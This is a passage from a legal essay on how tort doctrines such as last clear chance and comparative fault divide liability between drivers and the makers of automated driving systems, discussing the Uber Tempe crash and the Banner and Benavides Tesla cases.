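*Loach* supports this reasoning. Just as the Privy Council treated the railway as if its brake had worked, a court could treat a maker as if its system could have recognised the truck, provided carelessness was the reason it couldn't. Courts that follow the *Restatement* more strictly would probably refuse, and the driver would have to rely on a claim for defective design.

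The Tempe crash shows how a company's design choices can remove a chance to avoid or reduce harm. Uber's Volvos came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched both off while its own system was driving. Its system also ruled out emergency braking when braking could no longer prevent a collision, only soften it. IEEE Spectrum reports that Uber's engineers called this "action suppression". The NTSB found that both choices increased the risks of testing on public roads.

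The second choice resembles the two-second handover. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had been going at about that speed 1.2 seconds earlier, a rough calculation using the example's assumptions suggests that braking at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay would have cut the impact speed to about 26 mph. If Uber had argued that its system had no opportunity to soften the impact, a possible reply based on *Loach* is that Uber itself had removed the opportunity.

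The same reasoning applies to a driver who looks away after switching on supervised automation. If the truck's occupant sues her, she can't escape liability by proving that it was too late by the time she looked up. She resembles the blindfolded driver in Justice Lamont's Supreme Court of Canada judgment.

The Tempe car's human operator was supposed to watch the road and step in, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. The NTSB concluded that if she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the impact. On the *Loach* view, her chance to avoid the crash should count from when she ought to have been looking, so it doesn't matter that the one second she had after looking up was too short.

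The NTSB also called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. Uber had cut staffing from two operators per car to one and rarely checked how they behaved. So the operator had lost her chance to prevent the crash by not watching, and Uber had both disabled its machine and made her lapse more likely. *Loach* would treat both as still having had their chances, but it doesn't settle which chance should count. The machine's would come last because it reacts faster, but reaction speed has little to do with who behaved worse.

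### Two defendants and a bystander

A person inside the stopped truck may have done nothing wrong, and would then not need the last clear chance rule, which was made to help claimants who were careless themselves.

The last clear chance rule applies only when the claimant was negligent. In *Taylor v. Rierson* (1936), a North Carolina case, Florence Taylor was a passenger in a car that skidded on a wet street, crossed the centre line and hit an oncoming car. There was evidence that the other driver could have avoided the collision by turning three feet to his right. The estate of Taylor's driver argued that the other driver had the last clear chance and so was the sole cause of her injuries. The state's Supreme Court rejected the argument because Taylor hadn't been negligent, and both defendants remained liable for her $5,000 in damages.

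The Washington Supreme Court (1932) also held that a defendant can't use the rule as a defence, and the California Supreme Court said the rule's only purpose was to relieve the injured party. A British Columbia judgment quoted by BC Injury Law, a lawyer's blog, holds that causation doesn't depend on which defendant had the last clear chance. At least one trial court made an exception. In *Menter v. Barnes*, a 1942 federal case, a driver's passengers sued her and another driver, and the judge instructed the jury on last clear chance at her request. The jury cleared her and found against the other driver, who then asked for a new trial because of the instruction.

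The weight of authority is therefore against letting a maker avoid liability to an innocent bystander by arguing that the driver had the last clear chance, or letting a driver avoid it by arguing that the machine did. A jury can hold both the maker and the driver responsible, as a Florida jury did in a case reported in Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025).

This objection means the rule can't be applied directly in many crashes, but the timings still help to show whether each defendant would have prevented the harm by taking care. After the two-second handover, for example, the maker can show that no braking system could have stopped the car in time.

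The rule can also apply directly when the bystander was careless. The NTSB found that Herzberg's crossing was unsafe and broke Arizona law. If a similar crash happened in a state that still bars careless claimants, the victim's family could argue that both the company and the operator had a last clear chance to save the victim. An occupant of the truck could make the same argument if he had carelessly left it in the lane without lights.

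### When both could have stopped the car

With supervised automation, the driver and the machine are both supposed to be watching the road at the same time. For the first 1.4 seconds after the five-second handover, either could have prevented the collision. This overlap can be longer. Wyatt mentions a Tesla driver who missed a seven-second window before hitting a tractor-trailer at 74 mph. On the example's assumptions, there would have been about three seconds when either he or the car could have begun to stop in time.

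In 1927 the U.S. Supreme Court refused to apply last clear chance to two people who were running a vehicle together. Ellzey, a deputy marshal, was guarding a railway's telegraph lineman from strikers. The lineman drove their railway motor car too fast, and it left the rails and injured Ellzey. There was evidence that Ellzey had urged him on or failed to object. Justice Stone said the rule assumes that whoever had the later opportunity to prevent the harm was more culpable, and that courts had used it where the parties acted independently. Ellzey and the lineman were in a "common venture", so neither had a later opportunity than the other.

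A driver and a supervised system also run one vehicle together, which makes *Ellzey* a serious obstacle to using the rule. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Ellzey could see how fast the car was going. A driver who doesn't know that her car can't recognise stopped trucks hasn't joined in the maker's carelessness in the same sense. Ellzey is more like a driver who holds down the accelerator, overriding the system's speed control.

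The best reply to the objection is that the overlap varies with the type of automation. With unsupervised automation, a driver who may look away has no duty to use her chance until the system prompts her to take over, so only the machine's chance counts until then. With supervised automation, the machine has an extra second because it reacts faster. Reacting faster doesn't make a party more culpable, so Stone's assumption fails in that case, and the order of the two chances shouldn't decide who pays.

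### The advantage of letting go first

Taken literally, the last clear chance rule favors whoever gives up control first. A driver who hands control to the AI three seconds before impact leaves it with the only remaining chance to avoid the crash. A manufacturer could also benefit if its system returned control to the driver just before a crash.

In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery (2022) describes the Uber car as having handed control to its operator at the last second. He says decades of research show that people perform poorly when machines hand control to them. But the operator had even less to go on than "handed" suggests, because the automated system was still active when the car hit Herzberg. Uber's design relied on the operator to act 1.2 seconds before impact, yet KQED reported that the system was not designed to alert her.

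The requirement of a clear chance gives a good answer in takeovers like this. Even an alert driver in the example needs 1.5 seconds to respond, more than the 1.2 seconds available. The operator was at fault for not watching in the seconds before the takeover, and the system's late reliance on her doesn't add to that fault.

That requirement is less help against a driver who lets go first, because a machine may be able to use the little time she leaves it. *Loach* is a better answer to her. In the three-second case, the driver wasted her own chance while she was still driving, and pressing a button afterwards shouldn't erase that. The Canadian judgment *Cook v. Teh*, as quoted by Alexi, a legal research company, is similar. A defendant had carelessly created a danger that he could no longer escape. The judge rejected the argument that he should be absolved because the claimant should have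 kept a better lookout, calling it an attempt to revive last clear chance. In another British Columbia judgment, quoted by BC Injury Law, the court said that the party who was negligent first will usually be more at fault than one whose negligence resulted from it.

These replies don't make it wrong to give up control first. A driver who switches on an unsupervised system on a clear road, within its operating conditions, gives it plenty of time to deal with whatever comes next. The objection matters when the party giving up control has already used up most of the time available to stop.

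## How do courts now divide fault by percentage?

Most courts can now divide a loss among the parties at fault. Under this approach, called comparative fault, a jury, or a judge sitting without one, assigns each party a percentage of the fault and adjusts the damages to match. If an injured driver lost $100,000 and was 30 per cent to blame, she would normally recover $70,000.

### How Florida and California made the change

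William Jones died in a collision between a car and a truck, and his widow sued Philip Hoffman and the company Pav-a-Way, according to Quimbee's case summary *Hoffman v. Jones*. Florida still had the contributory negligence bar, which the state's Supreme Court had established 87 years earlier. An intermediate appeal court tried to drop it.

The Florida Supreme Court held that lower courts had no power to overrule it, saying this would create "chaos and uncertainty", as quoted in Syfert's *Hoffman v. Jones*. It then adopted comparative fault itself in 1973. One obstacle was a Florida statute that had adopted English common law as it stood on 4 July 1776. The court answered that English judges had no clear rule against careless claimants until *Butterfield* in 1809.

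*Hoffman* gives a claimant the part of her loss that matches the defendant's part of the combined negligence. If the loss is L, the defendant's negligence is d and the claimant's is c, she recovers:

L × d / (d + c)

So a truck driver who was three times as negligent as the person he hit pays three-quarters of the loss.

The Supreme Court of California followed in *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975). One evening in 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of oncoming traffic in Los Angeles to reach a service station. A taxi came over the crest of a hill and through a yellow light at about 30 mph, an unsafe speed there, and hit the back of her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so Li got nothing.

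The Supreme Court reasoned that if liability depends on fault, the extent of liability should depend on the extent of fault. It chose the "pure" form of comparative fault, in which a claimant who was 90 per cent to blame still recovers a tenth of her loss. Nineteen states then had a version that barred recovery by claimants who were at least as much at fault as the defendant. Supporters of a cut-off argued that it is wrong for someone more at fault to collect from someone less at fault. The court thought a cut-off just moved the "lottery" of the old rule to a new place, since a claimant 49 per cent at fault would recover about half her loss and one 50 per cent at fault would recover nothing.

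The court also abolished last clear chance. Several states had kept it alongside comparative fault, but the court saw it as a way of softening an all-or-nothing rule that no longer existed, and thought keeping it would give the claimant a "windfall". Suppose the taxi driver had seen Li turning and had plenty of time to stop. Under last clear chance, she would have recovered all of her damages, although her own turn helped cause the crash. After *Li*, his missed chance is a reason to assign him a higher percentage of fault, but she still bears her own share.

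### What goes into a percentage

Votruba (2020) points out in *Dividing Responsibility* that these rules settle what follows from a percentage but not how jurors should reach one. The American Law Institute's *Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000), part of its third *Restatement*, offers some guidance. Section 3 abolishes the special doctrines that excused careless claimants, including last clear chance. Section 8 lists two factors for setting each person's share. One is the nature of the conduct that created the risk, including whether the person knew of the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

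In a handover, the first factor distinguishes a driver who saw the van and pressed the button anyway from one who failed to look. It also distinguishes a maker whose tests had shown that its system missed stationary vans from one that had no reason to suspect this flaw.

Louisiana's Supreme Court gave a longer list of factors in *Watson v. State Farm* (1985), which the Louisiana Court of Appeal (1987) later used. It includes how great the risk was, what the person hoped to gain by taking it, whether she had to act in haste, and whether her abilities were superior or inferior. A driver who looks away to read a message gains very little. The ability factor is more awkward for the machine's maker, because a machine that reacts in half a second can deal with a sudden hazard better than a person can, at least if it can recognise the hazard.

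Some lists of factors for dividing fault explicitly include timing. Alexi's *Factors for assessing relative degrees of fault* gives a list from Canadian case law that includes who was negligent first and how much opportunity each person had to prevent the harm. These two factors can conflict after a late handover, since the driver was careless first but the machine had the better opportunity to prevent the harm at the end.

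British courts use a similar two-part test. They consider how blameworthy each party was and the "causative potency" of each party's conduct, or how much it contributed to the damage. Under the Law Reform (Contributory Negligence) Act 1945, they then reduce a careless claimant's damages by the amount they think "just and equitable", given her share of responsibility for the damage.

The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) shows how much discretion this leaves courts. A 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on an unlit Scottish road at dusk, stepped out from behind it and ran into the path of a car. The driver had been able to see the bus for at least 200 metres but kept going at about 50 mph. He couldn't have avoided her once she appeared, but he should have slowed to 40 mph or less for at least the last 100 metres. At 40 mph, he would have taken 1.12 seconds longer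 to cover that distance, which was enough time for her to get across.

The trial judge put 90 per cent of the responsibility on the girl, largely because she had moved in front of the car too late for the driver to avoid her. An appeal court cut her share to 70 per cent, and the Supreme Court cut it to 50 per cent by three votes to two.

The trial judge's reasoning is close to last clear chance. Lord Reed, who wrote for the majority, gave more weight to what the driver had done before the girl appeared. He thought the injury depended on both her decision to cross and the driver's speed and poor lookout, and that either of them could have prevented it. He also held the danger of a fast car against the driver. His judgment discusses several other collisions with pedestrians, which make a rough scale:

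| Case | What happened | Pedestrian's share |
|---|---|---|
| *Ehrari v Curry* | She stepped straight in front of a car going at a reasonable speed, and the driver reacted late | 70% |
| *Jackson v Murray* | She ran in front of a car that was going too fast | 50% |
| *Eagle v Chambers* | She was walking down the middle of a well-lit road, and a driver affected by alcohol failed to see her | 40% |
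| *Baker v Willoughby* | Both had a clear view for 200 yards, and neither reacted | 25% |
| *McCluskey v Wallace* | A ten-year-old crossed without looking, and a driver at a proper speed failed to notice her | 20% |

Drivers generally bear a larger share of the fault when they had more time to avoid the pedestrian. So a missed chance to avoid harm still counts under comparative fault, but it affects the size of a party's share.

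*Baker* is the most useful of these for supervised automation. The Court of Appeal thought it impossible to distinguish between two people who had the same long view of each other and did nothing, so it split the loss equally. The House of Lords disagreed and restored the trial judge's figure of 25 per cent, because two people can have the same chance to prevent harm without being equally to blame. The same reasoning fits the overlap after the five-second handover, when either the driver or the machine could have stopped the car. A jury dividing fault by percentage can ask what each should have been doing during that time.

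Lord Reed admitted that the comparison is partly artificial. A court is "not comparing like with like", because a careless defendant has breached a duty to someone else while a careless claimant has neglected her own interests. He thought this was less of a problem when a court divides a loss between two wrongdoers who are both liable for it. That suggests courts should find it somewhat easier to compare the driver and the maker when a bystander sues both than when the driver sues the maker over her own injuries.

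### Comparing a careless driver with a defective car

When a maker is strictly liable for a defect, there may be no carelessness on its side to compare with the driver's.

The leading American case is the Supreme Court of California's *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978). Kirk Daly's Opel hit a metal divider fence on a Los Angeles freeway at between 50 and 70 mph. The car spun, the driver's door flew open, and Daly fell out and died of head injuries. Both sides accepted that he would probably have had only minor injuries if he had stayed inside. His family blamed the door latch, saying the fence had pressed in its exposed push button. General Motors presented evidence that Daly was drunk and had used neither his seat belt nor the door lock.

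Opponents of dividing the loss said that this meant comparing "apples and oranges", because strict liability doesn't depend on fault. The court replied that even in ordinary negligence cases the comparison isn't exact, for much the same reason that Lord Reed later gave. It conceded that "equitable apportionment" might be a better name than comparative fault. Families like Daly's would still not have to prove that the maker was careless, but their damages would fall by the share that flowed from the victim's own carelessness. (The court nonetheless overturned the jury's verdict for General Motors, because the trial judge shouldn't have admitted the evidence about drink and safety equipment in that case.)

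Other rules reach the same result by defining fault broadly. In *Steinman v. Strobel*, a Missouri case on Cetient, the definition of "fault" includes conduct that makes someone strictly liable, misuse of a product, and an unreasonable failure to avoid an injury. This definition would cover a driver who looks at her phone while supervising a Level 2 system. The *Restatement* on defective products has a section on dividing responsibility among claimants, sellers and others (H2O, *Third Restatement § 17*).

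A more practical objection to *Daly* is that makers will have less reason to make products safe if they can pass part of the cost to careless users. The court considered this a small problem, since a maker cannot assume that the person its product injures will be careless. It added that the previous law was worse, because a user who knowingly took a risk recovered nothing, so a maker could benefit from a defect so obvious that the user must have noticed it.

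The first of those replies is weaker for supervised automation. The maker of a faulty door latch has no influence over whether it injures a sober driver or a drunk one. But because of automation complacency, the driver will often be inattentive when a supervised system fails, so its maker could expect to pay reduced damages in many of the claims against it. The best solution is to count the predictability of the driver's inattention against the maker when setting the percentages. Her carelessness would still reduce her damages, but by less.

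*Daly* also concerned a defect that did not contribute to the crash but made its consequences worse. The machine's failure to brake after the two-second handover could have had the same effect, since braking could only have made the collision less severe. If the maker was at fault for that failure, it should share responsibility only for the additional injuries.

### When a later error takes the whole loss

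A court divides damages only among parties whose conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. If a later error is serious and separate enough, the court can call it a superseding cause, and those at fault earlier pay nothing.

That is how Exxon lost its claim in *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996), decided by the U.S. Supreme Court. The tanker *Exxon Houston* broke away from an offshore mooring, and a loose oil hose threatened the ship. By 6:03 pm a small assist vessel had the hose under control, and by 6:30 the captain had taken the tanker safely out to sea. For the next hour and a half he did not have anyone plot the ship's position, though he could have. At 7:56 he began a turn towards the shore. When a crew member plotted the position at 8:04, the captain realised that the ship was heading for a reef. It ran aground moments later and was a total loss.

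Exxon sued the companies that operated and made the mooring. The trial court examined the captain's conduct first and found that his "extraordinary negligence" was the only proximate cause of the grounding. As his employer, Exxon therefore recovered nothing for the ship, and the court never had to decide who was at fault for the broken mooring.

On appeal, Exxon argued that comparative fault had made this doctrine unnecessary and that anyone whose fault was a factual cause of the loss should pay a share of the damages. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It saw no inconsistency in dividing damages by fault only among the proximate causes, and it thought some such limit was necessary because every event has causes stretching back indefinitely.

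The outcome resembles last clear chance applied against the claimant, but it did not rest only on the captain having acted last. The trial court also found that the ship had already reached safety, that the captain made his decisions "calmly, deliberately and without the pressure of an imminent peril", and that nobody could have foreseen his final turn.

Those conditions rarely hold when someone hands over control seconds before a crash. In the four-second example, a stationary van was already ahead when the driver handed over, and the car stayed in danger until it hit the van. The system's failure to brake therefore shouldn't relieve her of fault. The maker also can't easily argue that her inattention superseded its own fault, since it should expect drivers to fail to watch. *Sofec* would be more relevant if she had handed over carelessly at a busy junction and the system had driven safely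 for twenty minutes before hitting something else.

In the reverse situation, a driver who takes over with only a second to react and swerves the wrong way has no time to decide calmly, so her mistake is even less likely to count as a superseding cause.

Courts can also assign a large share of the fault to a later error without assigning all of it. In *Stapley v Gypsum Mines* (1953), which Lord Reed discussed in *Jackson*, an employer told two miners to bring down a dangerous roof and to stay out from under it until it was down. They gave up trying, and one of them went to work beneath the roof, which fell and killed him. Both men were at fault for giving up, but only he was at fault for going under the roof. The House of Lords raised his share from 50 to 80 per cent and left the employer responsible for the other 20 per cent because of the second miner's negligence.

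Lawyers disagree about how often a later wrong should excuse an earlier one. In *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) describe section 34 of another part of the third *Restatement*, which limits a person's liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. They imagine a car with a defect that makes it stall on a railway line. If a train driver has plenty of time to stop but runs the car down out of malice, the carmaker isn't liable, because murder isn't one of the risks that made the defect dangerous. For the same reason, the carmaker wouldn't be liable if a sinkhole swallowed the car.

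Under this approach, courts usually count both a careless handover and a careless design when they divide fault. A driver who switches on a system just before a hazard mainly risks that the system won't cope with it, while a system that misses stationary vans is dangerous mainly because the driver may miss them too.

Goldberg and Zipursky object that the *Restatement* doesn't describe what courts do. They argue that judges have long distinguished people who merely enable someone else's wrongdoing from those who injure someone directly, and hold enablers liable only on limited grounds. Under the *Restatement*, they say, a man who co-signs a car loan for a friend prone to road rage could be liable when the friend hits someone. A maker might use their argument to say that it had only enabled the driver's carelessness, but that would poorly describe a system that was steering the car when it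 hit the van.

### Dividing a $10 million loss

Suppose a crash causes a $10 million loss, and the jury finds the driver 60 per cent at fault and the maker 40 per cent. How much the injured person can recover depends on the rule the court applies and on whether that person is the driver or a blameless bystander.

| Who is injured | Rule | What the injured person can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Contributory negligence | Nothing |
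| Driver | Last clear chance | $10 million if the maker had the last clear chance, otherwise nothing |
| Driver | Pure comparative fault | $4 million from the maker |
| Driver | 51% bar | Nothing |
| Bystander | Several liability | $6 million from the driver and $4 million from the maker |
| Bystander | Joint liability | The full $10 million from either, but only once |

Under a 51% bar, a claimant recovers reduced damages if her fault is no more than half the total. By Votruba's count, 23 states had this rule in 2019, and another ten barred claimants whose fault reached 50%. Twelve had pure comparative fault. Florida, where *Hoffman* had introduced the pure form, switched to a 51% bar for most negligence claims in 2023, and Louisiana switched in 2026.

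Because of the bar, the driver recovers $5 million if she is 50 per cent at fault but nothing if she is 51 per cent at fault.

The first two rows of the table apply in the few places that keep contributory negligence. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* notes that the defence generally doesn't apply to strict liability or gross negligence. A driver there might therefore do better to claim that the car was defective than that its maker was careless. That option isn't available in North Carolina or Virginia, which don't recognise strict liability in tort for defective products.

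For an innocent bystander, the percentages may matter less than whether each defendant can pay. Each defendant owes only its own share under several liability, but under joint liability the bystander can collect the whole judgment from one of them, though not twice. *A Critique of the Restatement (Third), Apportionment* (2000) describes Pennsylvania's traditional rule of joint liability in these terms. A defendant who has paid more than its share can usually recover the excess from the others.

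Suppose the driver has $100,000 of insurance and no other money. Under several liability, the bystander gets $4.1 million and bears the other $5.9 million of his loss. Under joint liability, he gets the full $10 million, and the maker, which was 40 per cent at fault, pays $9.9 million of it. The third *Restatement* sets out separate rules for joint, several and mixed systems because the states disagree about who should bear the risk that a defendant can't pay.

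### How far the percentages can range

Votruba had people read about the same car accident and divide responsibility among the defendant, the claimant and outside factors. The share they gave the defendant varied widely, partly because some people tend to attribute behaviour to a person's character and others to the circumstances.

Her participants also preferred multiples of ten. If real juries do too, many will settle on an even split. A claimant who is 50% at fault recovers half of her damages in a state with a 51% bar, but nothing in a state that bars recovery at 50%. In the $10 million example, under a 51% bar, a jury choosing whether to assign the driver 50% or 60% of the fault would also be choosing between an award of $5 million and nothing.

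Judges are not much more exact. Lord Reed called apportionment "a somewhat rough and ready exercise", noted that judges also like round figures, and accepted that nobody can show a particular division to be correct. Appeal courts therefore normally change a division only if it falls outside the range of reasonable disagreement. In *Jackson*, three courts working from the same findings of fact awarded the girl 10, 30 and 50 per cent of her damages.

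In 2022 a Florida jury assigned Tesla 1 per cent of the fault for a fatal crash. Saunders (2025), in *An appeals court backs Tesla in a lawsuit over a fatal crash*, reports that Barrett Riley's parents had asked Tesla's mechanics to limit his car to 85 mph. A few weeks later the 18-year-old went back and had the limiter removed. In May 2018 he took a curve in Fort Lauderdale at 116 mph and lost control, and he and a passenger died. The jury found Tesla negligent over the limiter and set the damages at $10.5 million, so Tesla owed $105,000 for its share.

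Riley was driving the car himself, so the verdict is weak evidence of how a jury would treat an automated system. Three years later, another Florida jury put Tesla's share at 33 per cent in *Benavides*, where the driver had switched on the company's supervised automation. That share of Riley's damages would have been about $3.5 million. The facts of the two cases were very different, so the difference between the verdicts may be entirely reasonable. Votruba's results are better evidence that the choice of jury matters, because her participants disagreed about identical facts.

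## What have courts decided when automation was switched on before a crash?

Courts have decided very little about drivers who switch on a system in the last few seconds before a crash. The closest case, Jeremy Banner's, settled before anyone divided the fault. The fullest verdict so far, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, concerns a driver who had switched on his system earlier and then overrode part of it.

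### Ten seconds on US 441

*Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, an appeal court opinion by Judge Kuntz (2025), describes a crash on a Florida highway. Banner was driving a Tesla Model 3 south early one morning when a truck driver turned left across his path, allegedly after running a stop sign. About ten seconds before the collision, Banner had set the cruise control to 69 mph, 14 mph over the limit, and then switched on Autosteer, Tesla's steering function. The car detected no input from him on the wheel, brake or accelerator in the last eight seconds, and the system didn't brake either. The car went under the middle of the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed him.

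At 69 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so Banner handed over control roughly 300 metres before the crash. Under the reaction times and braking assumed in the earlier stopping-distance example, Banner would have had to start responding about 3.7 seconds before impact to stop in time, and the system about 2.7 seconds before. Both moments came well after the handover, so the system still had enough time to stop the car when he switched it on.

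Whether Banner or the machine had a real chance to stop depends on when the truck entered the lane, which the opinion doesn't include. The car hit the middle of the trailer, so the front of the truck must have entered the lane earlier. If the point of impact was 12 metres behind the truck's front bumper and the truck was crossing at 3 metres a second, it entered the lane four seconds before impact, and an alert driver could barely have stopped in time. At 5 metres a second, it entered 2.4 seconds before impact, and neither Banner nor the machine could have stopped in time by reacting at that point, though either could have slowed the car. An attentive driver might have gained a little time by noticing that the truck wasn't going to stop at its sign.

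These numbers affect how to interpret the eight seconds without input. If the truck was in view and moving into the road for four or five seconds, Banner probably wasn't watching. If it came out in the last second or two, even a careful driver might not have touched the controls before the crash. The wheel sensor measured turning force, so it couldn't show where he was looking.

The truck was probably not yet in the lane when Banner handed over control. If it had been, then on the same assumption about its length, it would have been crossing at little more than one metre a second. The danger therefore probably arose after the handover, and the better criticisms of Banner's decision concern the speed he chose and the road he was on. Tesla's instructions said Autosteer was for highways with a central divider and no cross-traffic.

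Banner's estate sued Tesla for negligence and strict liability. It said the car lacked an effective emergency braking system, which other makers had put in cheaper cars, and that Tesla knew Autopilot (the cruise control and Autosteer working together) failed to avoid obstacles. The estate pointed to eight similar incidents. Tesla replied that Banner was a software engineer who had repeatedly received warnings. According to the owner's manual, the cruise control was not a collision avoidance system and couldn't detect every object, especially above 50 mph. Each time he engaged Autosteer, he got a message to keep his hands on the wheel and be ready to take over.

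The appeal court didn't decide which side was right about the crash. The trial judge had allowed the estate to add a claim for punitive damages, which punish a defendant for extreme wrongdoing, in addition to compensation for the loss. He relied partly on evidence that Tesla knew about the risk of cross-traffic crashes but still let drivers use the system on roads with cross-traffic.

In February 2025, the appeal court reversed that order. Florida allows punitive damages for negligence only if the conduct is as bad as criminal manslaughter, so even gross negligence is not enough. The court held that the evidence didn't show Tesla knew or should have known that these features were likely to cause death or serious injury. Kuntz wrote that the features were "state-of-the-art" and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had warned drivers against misuse.

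Tesla could have met that description and still been partly at fault. The estate's claims for ordinary compensation were still pending, and a jury could have divided fault among at least three people or companies: Banner, Tesla and whoever was legally responsible for the truck. Because the estate sued in 2019, before Florida adopted its 51% bar, it could presumably have recovered something even if Banner was mostly to blame. But the case settled, so no jury decided each party's share of the fault.

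### The dropped phone on Card Sound Road

A jury did assign percentages of fault in *Benavides*. George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S home along a two-lane rural road in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which decided what could go to trial, lists the facts the two sides mostly accepted. McGee had switched on Autopilot, whose cruise control limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road. He then pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph. This overrode the speed control, but the car kept steering.

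McGee was on the phone with an airline, trying to book a flight, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. He dropped the phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction, and the car went straight through the stop sign into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. She died and he was badly hurt.

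McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking. At 62 mph, covering that distance takes about 11 seconds, and he needed to start responding no later than 3.5 seconds before impact. But the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, and it never warned him about them or used its emergency brakes.

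Autopilot shut itself off and showed a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the collision. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond would have had almost no time to brake, so the case against McGee has to rest on what he did before the alert.

The evidence about what the driver expected from the car is mixed. He testified that he knew it wouldn't stop for signs and that driving safely was still his job, but also that he thought it would stop for a parked car. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard had displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had also turned off emergency braking.

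Tesla had reason to know that McGee didn't always watch the road. When a driver ignored enough warnings, the car gave him a "strikeout" and disabled Autopilot, but he could get it back by stopping and shifting into park, then back into drive. McGee got 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on the drive that ended in the crash. Tesla's records showed this misuse, but it didn't significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

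The order also says that McGee was in a better position than Tesla to avoid the crash in the last five seconds. If the court had put the whole loss on whoever had the better last chance to avoid the crash, that would have been close to a complete defence for Tesla. Judge Beth Bloom nonetheless let a jury decide the main design claims, which concerned choices Tesla had made long before those five seconds. According to Marquette University Law School, she thought a reasonable jury could find two defects in Autopilot: it worked on roads it wasn't designed for, and it did too little to make drivers pay attention.

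### From $129 million to $42.6 million

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, as Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. It awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla had to pay only its own share of each sum:

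| | Jury's figure for the loss | Tesla's 33 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's parents | $59 million | $19.47 million |
| Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.57 million |

McGee's share came to about $86.4 million. He had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed amount, which may have been much less.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the judgment to about $243 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026). The punitive damages, which make up most of the judgment, did not depend on how the jury divided the fault. For estimating a maker's share of an ordinary loss, Tesla's 33 per cent share of the fault in *Benavides* is therefore a better guide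 than the $243 million total.

Even the 33 per cent is hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how much each complaint against Tesla contributed to it. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) lists the plaintiffs' three complaints about the design: Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on unsuitable roads, it didn't monitor them with a camera, and the car didn't brake automatically for hazards outside its lane. The plaintiffs also said the warnings were inadequate. The jurors might have thought that the car should have braked, or that no car could be expected to brake in those circumstances but Tesla should have locked McGee out after so many strikeouts.

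### Was the driver the only cause?

Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict or order a new trial. In its motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash and that no car would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" It said its system matched or exceeded industry standards and McGee neither read nor followed its warnings. It also called the plaintiffs' expert evidence speculative, because the experts had not identified any 2019 car with all the features they wanted.

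The point about the accelerator is a good answer to the complaint about braking, and one of the plaintiffs' own experts never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have triggered. But the point about the accelerator doesn't explain why the car gave no warning. According to the manual, the collision warning system monitored up to 525 feet ahead, a distance the car covered in about 5.8 seconds. A warning at that range would have given McGee more than two seconds to look up before his last chance to stop, and it would have left him in control of the accelerator. Tesla could reply that a system that sounded an alarm for every parked car beside a road would annoy drivers until they ignored it. That is a real drawback, although a false alarm is less dangerous than needless hard braking.

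McGee's use of the accelerator also doesn't rebut the complaints about unsuitable roads and inattentive drivers. If Autopilot had refused to work on Card Sound Road, or had stayed off after the strikeout earlier in the drive, McGee would have had to steer for himself. The question is whether he would still have taken his eyes off the road for so long. One of the plaintiffs' experts thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash. Another conceded that she couldn't know whether McGee would have used his phone without Autopilot. Other drivers had run the same stop sign in cars without it.

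This seems to be the weakest part of the plaintiffs' case, but it is more than a guess, because reaching down to the floor is much easier when the car is holding its lane. Jurors often have to decide what someone would probably have done in slightly different circumstances, and they don't need to be certain.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group supporting Tesla in the appeal, argues that reckless misuse by a third party breaks the chain of causation. It compares the case to *Meador v. Apple*, in which a court refused to hold Apple liable for a driver distracted by an iPhone. But Autopilot, unlike a phone, does part of the driver's job, and Tesla can see from its own records that some drivers then neglect the rest. McGee's 23 strikeouts make it hard to call his inattention unforeseeable.

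The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, objects that the plaintiffs faulted Tesla for leaving out features they wouldn't have demanded in a car without Autopilot. On that reasoning, Tesla might have reduced its liability by offering no driver assistance, which could lead to more deaths if such systems prevent more crashes than they cause. Makers could respond to the verdict by dropping driver assistance, but they could also limit it to suitable roads or monitor drivers better, which would keep most of the benefit. The Chamber's warning that jurors may judge a 2019 car by later standards is more convincing, since Florida law requires them to use the knowledge available when the car was built.

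In February 2026, Bloom upheld the verdict. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Adam Boumel, said Tesla had put Autopilot on the roads before it was ready or safe.

### What the appeal could change

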